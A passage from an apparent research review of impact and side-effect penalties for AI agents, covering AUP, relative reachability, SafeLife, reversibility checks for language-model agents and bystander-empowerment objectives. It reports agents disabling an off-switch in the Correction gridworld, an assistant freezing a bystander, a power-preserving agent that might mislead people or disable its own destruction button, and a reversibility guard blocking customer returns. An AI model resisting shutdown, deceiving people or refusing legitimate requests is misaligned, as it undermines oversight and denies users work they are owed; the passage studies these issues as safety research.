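The remedy is for the agent to simulate two histories and compare the values at the end of each. In the first it acts and then does nothing for several steps, and in the second it does nothing throughout. In Correction, the first history ends with the agent running and the second with it shut down, so the penalty is large. Turner and colleagues compared the values at a single future step, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a discounted average of the values at all future steps.

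Looking ahead can still leave an agent with no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent foresees this, so it is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so walking away brings no further penalty. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the agent is penalised again for closing the door, because that saves a vase that inaction would have broken.

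With the never-acted baseline, the agent would close the door, because the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed at home. This baseline encourages an agent to undo its effects, which is right for the door but wrong for the rescued vase. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the effect is part of the task. They recommend combining the never-acted baseline with a task reward that gives reward in every state where the task is complete. This returns some of the work to the designer, but that work is specifying what the agent should do, which a reward function has to cover anyway.

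Both inaction baselines also depend on what counts as "doing nothing". In an example from the 2018 paper, an agent is driving a car on a winding road, and the car will crash if the agent does nothing. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. A default such as "follow the road" would fix this example, but Krakovna and colleagues concede that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

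### Rewarding the ability to do a later task

The 2020 paper derives its penalty from the assumption that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. At each step, the current task ends with probability 1 − γ and the agent faces a new one, much as it learns its goal with a fixed probability in the delayed-specification game. Each possible new task is to reach a particular state, and in the experiments all states are equally likely. The agent's extra reward is its average optimal value over these tasks.

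On its own, this extra reward makes the agent interfere. Krakovna and colleagues define an incentive to interfere as follows: take away the task reward, and see whether some other policy beats the default one. In their smallest example, the world moves by default from one state to another, from which there is no return, and the agent can prevent this by staying where it is. It gains by doing so whenever

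F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the next task will require the original state and the later one. At γ = 0.9, the original state needs to be only slightly more than a tenth as likely as the later one.

To prevent interference, the future-task method adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy since the beginning. The real agent receives the reward for a future task only once both agents have reached the goal state. In a deterministic world, the value of a task is therefore the smaller of the two agents' values. At the fork, the reference agent waits at the start, where the three possible tasks have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.9. A real agent that has entered P and cannot leave gets 0.9 for the task of reaching P, although it is already there, and nothing for the other two. The average over the three tasks falls from 0.93 to 0.3, a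 loss of 0.63, which equals the relative reachability penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues show that the new method and relative reachability create the same incentives in deterministic worlds, and prove that no policy earns more of the extra reward than the default policy. The new method should therefore have the same weakness over shutdown as relative reachability. If the reference agent is switched off, it can't complete any task, so the real agent loses nothing by keeping itself running. None of the gridworlds in the 2020 paper tests for this.

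Random events complicate the guarantee. Suppose a person who walks into the room knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should let the person break the vase in that one case and avoid breaking it in the other nine. To do this, it would have to compare its effects with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average over all occasions. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

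Their experiments used the sushi restaurant, a vase in the agent's path, the crate puzzle and a set of box-pushing puzzles in which the agent collects coins. The table gives the average number per episode of interferences in the restaurant and of side effects in the other environments.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Crate | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
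| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding an agent for being able to return to the start doesn't make it careful with the boxes when the task itself is irreversible. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it loses that reward whether or not it moves the boxes. The future-task agent goes round the boxes because some later task might require moving them.

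These results come from exact calculations, which ran out of memory when the puzzle had three boxes. A small neural network that estimated the values could handle that puzzle and reduced the average number of side effects from 3 to 1.04. In the easier environments, the network was less reliable than the exact method, causing 0.12 side effects per episode with the vase and 0.22 with the crate.

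## Estimating forgone value in large environments

The value gaps calculated so far used exact optimal values. Finding these requires solving the Bellman equation for every state, which is impractical when there are billions of states. In a large environment, an agent must estimate the values, usually by training a neural network on its own experience. The gaps it calculates from these estimates include estimation error as well as opportunity cost.

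### Errors that look like opportunity cost

Suppose an action and doing nothing are both worth 5 for every auxiliary goal, so the correct penalty is zero. The agent's estimate of each value is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, and the errors are independent. The two estimates agree half the time and differ by 2 the other half. The estimated gap therefore averages 1, and AUP gives the action an average penalty of λ instead of zero.

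Adding more auxiliary goals doesn't help, because the average over goals converges to 1 instead of 0. The earlier calculation of how many goals a designer needs accounted only for the error from sampling too few.

The same noise has less effect on large gaps. A true gap of 1 is estimated as 1.5 on average, while the estimate for a gap of 2 or more is correct on average. Noise therefore makes harmless actions look more like harmful ones. If the designer lowers λ so that the agent will act at all, the penalty for real losses falls too.

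Errors that affect both values equally cancel out. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves that the sum of the gaps is wrong by at most twice the sum of the largest possible errors for each goal. In the example, this limit is 2 per goal, and the error reaches it when one estimate is 1 too high and the other is 1 too low.

Estimates can also miss forgone value. If a network assigns the same value to a room with an intact vase and a room with a broken one, the estimated gap is zero, however much the vase matters.

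Some errors come from what the agent has failed to learn. In the fork with a way back, entering P leaves a value of 7.29 for the goal "be at G". But an agent that learns this goal by trial and error soon goes straight to G, and may never learn how to get there from P. If its policy at P is to stay put, it will value entering P at 0. The estimated penalty is then 4.5λ instead of 0.855λ, the same as if P had no exit. When P does have no exit, an agent without a model can discover this only by entering it.

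### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a test environment on Conway's Game of Life, where the cells of a grid live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. The eight cells surrounding the agent are frozen, so it can disrupt a changing pattern just by walking up to it. Wainwright and Eckersley thought AUP needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments.

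Turner and colleagues tested this method in SafeLife in 2020. In three of their tasks, the agent earns reward by keeping grey cells alive in marked areas, and in the fourth by removing red cells. The levels also contain green cells, which don't affect the reward. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. It uses the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least amount of moving needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

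The gridworld experiments had used a random reward for every state. A network would need an enormous amount of experience to learn the value of such a goal in SafeLife, so Turner and colleagues generated one with more structure:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, learns to reduce each screen to a single number. That number becomes the auxiliary reward.
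3. The agent spends a million steps learning action values for this reward.
4. The researchers freeze those values and train a new agent on the task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty whose weight λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose what the auxiliary goal rewards. The third stage uses a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which estimates the value of the policy it is training. The penalty therefore depends on the value the agent has learnt to attain, which may be well below the optimal value.

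Turner and colleagues mainly compared the AUP agent with PPO trained on the task reward alone. They also tested DQN, another standard algorithm, and a "naive" agent that lost reward for every cell that differed from the start of the level. Another version of AUP used a random weighted sum of the pixels instead of the autoencoder's number. The table compares the main AUP agent with PPO.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's |
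|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Grey cells, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Grey cells, with random new yellow cells | 11% higher | 39% |
| Removing red cells | about the same | about 75% |

Wainwright and Eckersley speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce task performance. Two of the four results go against this. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn, which is possible because neither agent was close to optimal.

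The naive agent caused fewer side effects than AUP when removing red cells and in the levels with more green cells. Nothing else was moving in those levels, so a penalty for any change from the start came close to measuring the side-effect score directly. The penalty also discouraged harmless changes, and the naive agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. The starting-state baseline had caused similar problems in the gridworlds.

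The size of AUP's advantage is uncertain. In a second set of runs on the first task, with different randomly generated levels but the same settings, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, rather than 28 per cent. The main experiments also tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, side effects tended to increase, but even the worst AUP settings had a lower side-effect score than PPO.

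### What a single goal can reveal

Testing a single goal can show that opportunity cost exists, but it can't rule it out and may give a poor estimate of its size. In the fork without a way back, random rewards for P and G gave an average gap of 3.33, but the gap was below 1 for 19 per cent of goals. A designer who sampled only one of these goals would conclude that the choice between P and G hardly mattered.

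Turner and colleagues explain the good results from a single goal in SafeLife much as they explained the gridworld results. They suggest that destroying patterns lowers the optimal value for many goals at once. The autoencoder probably helped too. To reconstruct a screen from one number, it has to encode something that varies a lot between screens, perhaps the number of living cells, which destroying patterns would affect. The random sum of pixels, which lacked this advantage, did little to reduce side effects in three of the tasks, though it cut them by 48 per cent when yellow cells appeared at random. A goal tied to the most visible variation could still miss a small change that matters a great deal, and the side-effect score would detect that change only if it involved green cells.

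Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. The autoencoder may explain this. As they describe the experiment, it produced only one number regardless of how many goals they used, so every goal would have rewarded the same thing, except perhaps at a different scale. If so, the experiment compared several estimates of one goal's values and didn't test whether a more varied set of goals would do better.

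### Adjusting the penalty to observed harm

Turner and colleagues found that the SafeLife agent stopped moving when λ was too high. Overman and Bayati propose adjusting λ while the agent is working. They also replace AUP's action values with scores from any source, such as a safety check or a small language model.

At each step, the agent rates the available actions by how well they serve its task, and a set of "overseers" score the same actions. One action serves as a safe baseline. The penalty Δ for any other action is the sum, over overseers, of the absolute difference between its score and the baseline's. The agent takes the action with the highest task rating minus λΔ, and then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which measures how harmful the action was. The update is

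λ(next) = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the loss rate the designer will tolerate and η is the step size. Harm makes the agent more cautious, and harmless steps gradually make it less so.

If we add up these updates over T steps, we find that the average loss exceeds α by the total change in λ divided by ηT. The change in λ is limited. Above some level λ̄, the penalty outweighs every possible advantage, so the agent always takes the baseline action, causes no loss, and λ falls. It can overshoot λ̄ by at most one step of size η. Therefore

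average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting value. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the bound is 11 percentage points above the target after 100 steps and 1.1 points above it after 1,000.

The result holds for any sequence of states the agent encounters, provided that the baseline never causes harm, the agent observes each loss accurately, and every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty. Delays in observing the loss only slow convergence, but a judge that consistently underestimates harm can leave the true rate permanently above the target.

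All of this holds even if the overseers' scores are uninformative. If the scores were random numbers, fixed in advance for each state and action, every action except the baseline would almost certainly have a positive penalty. The agent would still meet its target in the long run, if necessary by taking the baseline action most of the time. So a loss rate close to the target doesn't show that the scores measure opportunity cost or anything else.

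More accurate scores reduce the caution needed. Suppose every harmful action has a true penalty of at least 4 and a task rating at most 1 above the baseline's. Then λ = ¼ is enough to prevent all harm. If errors in the scores add up to at most 1, the estimated penalty could be 2 too low, and the agent may need λ = ½. If the errors could add up to 2, a harmful action might have an estimated penalty of zero, and no value of λ would be sure to prevent it.

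Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, played the games, while five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each action for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The baseline was the action that Sonnet judged to have the fewest violations. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

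| Target rate | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In the first game, the agent could avoid many violations without losing reward. In the second, it lost a fifth of the reward even with the loosest target. Sonnet's judgments determined both the baseline and the loss, so the rates are only as accurate as those judgments.

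These scores no longer measure the optimal value an agent gives up. Haiku rates how honest or fair an action looks, which has little to do with what the player can achieve afterwards. An honest, harmless action that closes off half the story could get the same scores as the baseline and so incur no penalty.

The scores were true optimal values in one smaller experiment, a gridworld with eight species whose numbers rose and fell with the seasons. An agent with adjustable λ earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP with a fixed λ, at nearly the same rate of harmful steps. The adjustable agent was more willing to move in winter, when there were fewer animals to harm. But in a pair of sample runs, one in summer and one in winter, it harmed 116 animals in total, compared with 107 for the fixed agent. The method controlled how often the agent caused harm, but treated a step that harmed one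 animal the same as a step that harmed ten.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for rare catastrophes. The same applies to irreversible choices. An agent that takes the wrong branch once in a thousand steps has a very low loss rate, but it can't use what it learns to reverse the choice.

### Language-model agents and actions they can't undo

Language-model agents increasingly use software tools to edit files, send emails or change bookings. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents EELMA, a method for estimating how much such an agent's actions influence its future, without specifying a goal. EELMA learns from text transcripts how much knowing the agent's current action improves predictions of a later state. In text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi, where exact calculation was possible, its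 estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values.

EELMA measures the influence an agent has under its own policy, which can differ greatly from what the agent gives up. At the terminal fork, an agent that always goes to P scores zero because its action is certain, even though its opportunity cost is the maximum possible. An agent that chooses by coin toss there scores 0.9 bits at γ = 0.9. An agent in the three-state world that chooses purple or green by coin toss and then stays there gets the same score, even though it could turn back and its value gap is only 1.9, compared with 10 at the terminal fork.

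Most other recent work addresses the narrower question of whether the agent can undo an action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which one can always roll back by deleting text, from what the agent has changed in the world. It classifies actions by whether their effects on the world can be reversed, and leaves out the time and computation already spent. In the three-state world, time was all the agent lost by making a wrong move.

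*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each proposed action a reversibility score between 0 and 1. A person first writes down which tools undo which others, and at what loss. The program then looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the agent's plan and scores the plan by its least reversible step. In the main experiment, it blocked anything that scored below 0.8.

In simulated customer service, POLAR raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of six language models and three kinds of business. Four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, but five got worse on retail tasks. In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may well have asked for. A return may be hard to reverse, but if the customer wants it, processing it causes no net loss to the customer's goal.

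The airline results may not be due to the reversibility scores. When Kang and colleagues removed nearly all the information about how to undo actions, so that POLAR blocked almost every change, one model improved by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full system. They conclude that they haven't shown a benefit beyond that of refusing to act. The task reward also doesn't measure how much harm the blocking prevented.

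Another approach is to train the model to recognise irreversible actions instead of blocking them from outside. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small models to ask for confirmation before such actions, including sending an email, which the recipient can't unread. The habit transferred only partly to unfamiliar tools, apparently because the models had associated it with particular tool names. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) found a similar limit in robotics. A vision-language model could barely identify irreversible states when asked directly. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations did much better, but failed on structurally different kinds of task.

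Even people have trouble deciding what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes, from those that only read data to those whose effects nobody can undo. An action counts as exactly reversible only if a full record of the previous state exists, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, he agreed with only 75. In 67 of the other cases, he judged the effects harder to undo than originally rated, and in 6 he judged them easier.

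The experiments also show why restoring the previous state can be the wrong aim. If an agent edits a file and then restores its saved copy after a colleague has added a paragraph, the colleague's work is lost. This would still count as a complete success if the only measure were whether the agent can return to its starting state. Merging the versions kept the new paragraph when the edits were in separate places, but someone still had to resolve overlapping edits.

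## A locked store: options kept by the agent and lost by someone else

An agent that deletes a colleague's paragraph by restoring an old file loses none of its own options. AUP and relative reachability both depend on what the agent itself could achieve, so the penalty for the colleague's loss can be small. A small example with two parties shows how much their losses can differ.

A store is either open or locked. The agent has the key, and at each step it can open the store, lock it or leave it as it is. A bystander needs the store open but has no key. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's optimal values for the two states differ by at most 1 under any goal, because it can switch between them in one step. The bystander receives a reward of 1 for every step the store is open, so its value is 10 if the store stays open and 0 if it stays locked.

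Patience affects the agent and the bystander differently because only the agent can undo the move. At γ = 0.99, the agent's gap is still at most 1, while the bystander's is 100.

Suppose AUP uses two auxiliary goals, "store open" and "store locked", each with a reward of 1 per step. Locking the store changes each attainable value by 0.9, so the penalty is 0.9λ. If the agent's task gives a reward of ½ for each step the store is locked, locking it is worth 4.5 to the agent, so the agent will lock it unless λ is above 5. If the penalty were instead based on the bystander's loss, it would be 9λ, and any λ above ½ would keep the store open.

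Raising λ doesn't solve the problem. Locking a second store that nobody uses would incur the same AUP penalty, so a λ high enough to protect the bystander would also stop the agent from locking that store. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) proves a related result about learning. If neither an agent's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to another party, the agent learns the same behaviour whichever outcomes harm that party.

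The bystander loses 10 only if the agent never unlocks the store. If the agent unlocked it on the next step and then left it open, the bystander would lose only 1. If the agent unlocked it with probability 1/10 at each step, the bystander would lose 5.26 on average. So "the bystander's optimal value" is ambiguous until we say what the agent will do. If we assume the best joint plan for the bystander, the agent unlocks the store immediately, and the gap is 1 for both parties. That assumption is risky because an agent could plan at every step to unlock the store on the next one and never do it.

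### Impact as a change in what someone can get

Turner holds that an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. In his example, the ocean submerges a forest, which makes deer less able to survive there and fish more able. The same event can affect two parties differently because they differ in goals, capabilities, location or knowledge. At the store, the agent and the bystander differ in capability because only the agent has a key.

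Readers tested this view in the comments on Turner's post *Attainable Utility Theory*. One pointed out that a passenger's destination matters a great deal to what a taxi driver does next, even if the driver likes all destinations equally. Turner replied that the driver has learned something, but their ability to get what they want hasn't changed. Another reader imagined the destruction of a distant planet where joy and suffering exactly cancelled out by the observer's own morality, and thought this would still feel like a big deal. Turner said that to him it would feel like learning a new fact.

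These replies clarify what Turner means by impact, but they give someone with different intuitions little reason to accept his definition. He concedes that his claim is tautological and says it is meant to shift attention from objects such as vases to what people can achieve.

He also says people feel impacted when their beliefs about what they can get change. A bystander who hasn't tried the door yet feels no impact. An impact penalty should measure the actual change in what people can get, because an agent could avoid a penalty on changes in their beliefs by hiding the lock.

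Turner divides impact into value impact, which matters to agents with particular goals, and objective impact, which matters to agents in general. He imagines robots that care only about collecting pebbles. If their pebbles turn into obsidian, the robots lose everything they value, but few others would mind. An asteroid hitting Earth matters to almost anyone living there, whatever their goals. It needn't matter to a pebble collector on another planet, so objective impact can depend on an agent's location even though it is independent of the agent's goals.

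POWER, the average of normalised optimal value over many goals, can measure the objective part. Suppose the bystander is outside the store and, if it is open, can go in and out freely. If the rewards for being inside and outside are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, locking the store lowers the bystander's POWER from ⅔ to ½. The bystander loses nothing under the half of possible goals that favour staying outside, and an average of ⅓ per step under the rest.

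One reader asked Turner about impacts that matter to around half of all agents, and the store is such a case. Another objected that money, one of Turner's examples of something useful for many goals, would be useless on a planet that traded only in pebbles. Turner accepts that context matters. The distinction is therefore better understood as a matter of degree that depends on the range of goals and the environment.

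### The agent's own abilities as a proxy

Turner pointed out in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast that a task such as crossing a room includes nothing about interfering with other agents. AUP uses the agent's own abilities as a proxy for what others might lose, so the designer doesn't have to know what anyone else wants.

The proxy works well if people act through the agent. Turner made this point about SafeLife, where people can affect a level only through the agent, so preserving the agent's abilities also preserves ours. Likewise, if the bystander could tell the agent to unlock the store, the bystander would be one step away from an open store, and the gap would be 1 for both. The proxy doesn't protect a bystander who can't instruct the agent.

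Rohin Shah raised the general problem in a discussion with Turner and Krakovna. If impact is a change in what someone can attain, preventing harmful impact on a person means preserving that person's abilities, and it is unclear why preserving the agent's abilities would do this. Shah's best suggestion was that an agent with little power might leave everyone else roughly as able to pursue their goals as they would be without the agent. He doubted that the penalty would keep the agent's power low unless the penalty was strong enough to stop the agent from doing anything. Locking the store presents a further difficulty because it harms the bystander without changing the agent's power at all.

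### Penalising only gains in power

Turner later proposed penalising an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. He conjectures that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give agents a reason to seek power, which agents do in order to achieve those goals. An agent's measured options can differ from its real influence, and Turner hoped that using the agent's actual goal instead of auxiliary ones would reduce this difference.

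The penalty for taking action a in state s is

λ · max(E[V\*_R(s′)] after a − E[V\*_R(s′)] after doing nothing, 0) / (V\*_R(s) − Q\*_R(s, do nothing))

The numerator includes only gains. The denominator is how much the agent would lose on its own goal by doing nothing for one step. Dividing by this loss keeps the penalty from vanishing when the gains are small compared with what the agent can already attain.

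The agent that earns ½ per step while the store is locked has an optimal value of 5 when the store is locked and 4.5 when it is open, so the agent gains 0.5 by locking it. Waiting a step would lose the agent 0.45. The penalty is therefore about 1.11λ, and the agent locks the store if λ is below 4.05, whether or not anyone needs what is inside. If it locks the door by accident during an unrelated task, its ability to complete that task doesn't change, so there is no penalty.

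Krakovna made the same objection with a more dangerous example. If an AI system's task is to design viruses in a laboratory, this penalty discourages it from reading biology textbooks, because reading them would make it better at the task, but not from letting a virus escape, which could kill most people without helping the system design more viruses.

Turner agreed that the method would do badly in SafeLife, but he was thinking of far more capable agents, for which he thought power-seeking might be the main danger. He gave his conjecture a 70 per cent chance of being true. Krakovna was unconvinced because pandemics and accidental nuclear war could destroy a great deal without anyone taking over the world.

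Shah questioned whether the idea was coherent. Turner had compared it to a factory manager whose employer wants as many paperclips as possible this month but forbids any increase in production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours or switch to better steel. He also asked what it would mean to work towards curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner thought these were good questions and left them open.

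The experimental evidence is limited. Turner tested the penalty in Correction, the gridworld with an off-switch. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, compared with 1 or lower under the simple version of AUP. This suggests that the penalty can discourage an agent from resisting shutdown, but Correction has no bystander who could lose options.

### Adding other people's values to the reward

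A more direct approach is to include the bystander's value in the agent's reward. In *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), an agent completes its task, and then others act in the environment it leaves behind. On finishing in state s′, the agent receives an additional reward of

γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a value function that someone might have, and P(V) is its probability. The agent doesn't need to know how many others there are or what they can do. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much the others' prospects count, and α₁ sets how much the agent's own reward counts.

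Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in Craft-World, a gridworld in which agents collect wood and a hammer to make a box in a locked factory. There is only one key. In one experiment, two agents worked at the same time. The second followed a fixed policy, and the first received α₂ times the second agent's reward on top of its own.

| Weight on the second agent, α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
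|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so the first agent returns it if it gives the second's reward a weight above 1/90. Letting the second agent go first moves 8 points of reward from the first agent to the second, which is worthwhile only if the second's reward has more weight than the first's. At the locked store, the agent gains 4.5 from locking the door and the bystander loses 9, so the agent leaves it open if the bystander's weight, α₂, is above ½.

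Giving more weight to one agent can harm another. In a second gridworld, one agent has a garden on the shortest path to the exit and loses 20 if anyone walks through it. If the acting agent gives the garden's owner a weight of 1, it takes the long way. If the weight is 10, it loses 50 to build a fence, and a third agent then has to take the long way too.

The designer can also combine the values differently. In another example, several agents want to play with the same doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. If the first agent maximises the average value, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it maximises the lowest value any agent might have, it leaves the doll where the most distant agent has the shortest walk. If it receives no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll in place, because moving the doll would make one agent worse off.

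The hardest part is obtaining the value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but don't develop a method. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) estimates another agent's value from the reward the learner would get if they swapped places. This works only if the two want some of the same things. At the store, the agent would also have to imagine itself without the key, or it would conclude that a locked door hardly matters.

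Even known values may not be comparable. If we multiply the bystander's rewards by 10, the weight needed to keep the store open falls from ½ to 1/20, though nothing about the store has changed. An agent may also put off finishing its task if others' expected values are negative, since those values count only once it finishes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will finish if γ is 1, every step gives it a negative reward and finishing is always possible.

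### Helping one person and disempowering another

Some researchers have the agent increase people's options so that it doesn't need to know their values. An assistant can increase its user's options and still harm others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure this harm using empowerment, defined here as how much knowing a person's actions helps predict the state a few steps later. An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over time is lower than it would have been with a reference assistant.

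The experiment used 400 generated layouts of a five-by-five grid containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that can block the way. In each layout, one assistant was trained to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising user's empowerment | Inferring user's goal |
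|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

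Their definition counts any fall in empowerment, however small, so estimation error alone might produce a rate near 50 per cent for an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander. The 96 per cent figure is much stronger evidence than the figures in the first two rows.

The rates also depend on the reference assistant, which acts at random. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left it there. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. In the store example too, whether failing to help counts as harm depends on the reference. If the store is already locked and the agent leaves it locked, the bystander loses 4.5 when measured against an agent that opens or locks the store at random on each step, but nothing when measured against an agent that does nothing.

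Yang and colleagues argue that AUP and relative reachability can miss this kind of loss because a state may stay reachable even if the bystander's actions no longer determine whether anyone reaches it. Empowerment can also miss the loss if the bystander always walks into the store when it is open. Knowing the action then adds no information, so by the formal definition the bystander has no empowerment to lose when the door is locked.

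As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and the researchers have no principled way to choose how much weight to give each person.

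### Sharing power between people

With equal weights, a gain of more than one bit of empowerment for the user would justify taking one bit from the bystander. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a sum that prevents some of these trades. They measure a person's power by how reliably, and how soon, the person could attain each of a wide range of goals, given how everyone is likely to behave. Someone who can choose with certainty between k goals has log₂ k bits of power. If person h has I_h bits, the group's power is

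P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I_h)

where ξ is a positive number that controls how strongly the formula protects people with little power.

Suppose that ξ is 1, the user has one bit of power, and the bystander can choose between being inside the store and being outside it, which is also one bit. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If the agent locks the store, the bystander has zero bits and contributes 2⁰ = 1 to the sum. The user's contribution is always above zero, so the sum exceeds 1 and P falls below 0, however much power the user gains. Gains for two users could outweigh the bystander's loss, but only if each user went from a choice of two goals to a choice of more than four. At ξ = 2, even unlimited gains for three users would not outweigh it.

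Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that individuals have minimal rights. Under the formula, preserving one person's last remaining choice could also outweigh a large benefit to many others. At ξ = 10, it would outweigh any gain to 1,023 people who each start with one bit.

With this approach, the agent doesn't have to ask what people currently want, but it still needs a model of how they would behave if they had each possible goal. The designer must also decide which goals to include. If none of those goals requires the store, locking it doesn't reduce the bystander's power.

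An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), cautiously suggested that such an objective might be safer than maximising utility directly. The 2026 paper supports the idea with proofs and toy models, and leaves tests in large environments with real people to future work. Some of the predicted behaviour is less reassuring. The agent might mislead people about one another if accurate beliefs would make them less able to achieve their goals. It would usually let people pause it, unless they were likely to do so often or relied heavily on its help. But it would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would lose its help for good if the button were pressed.
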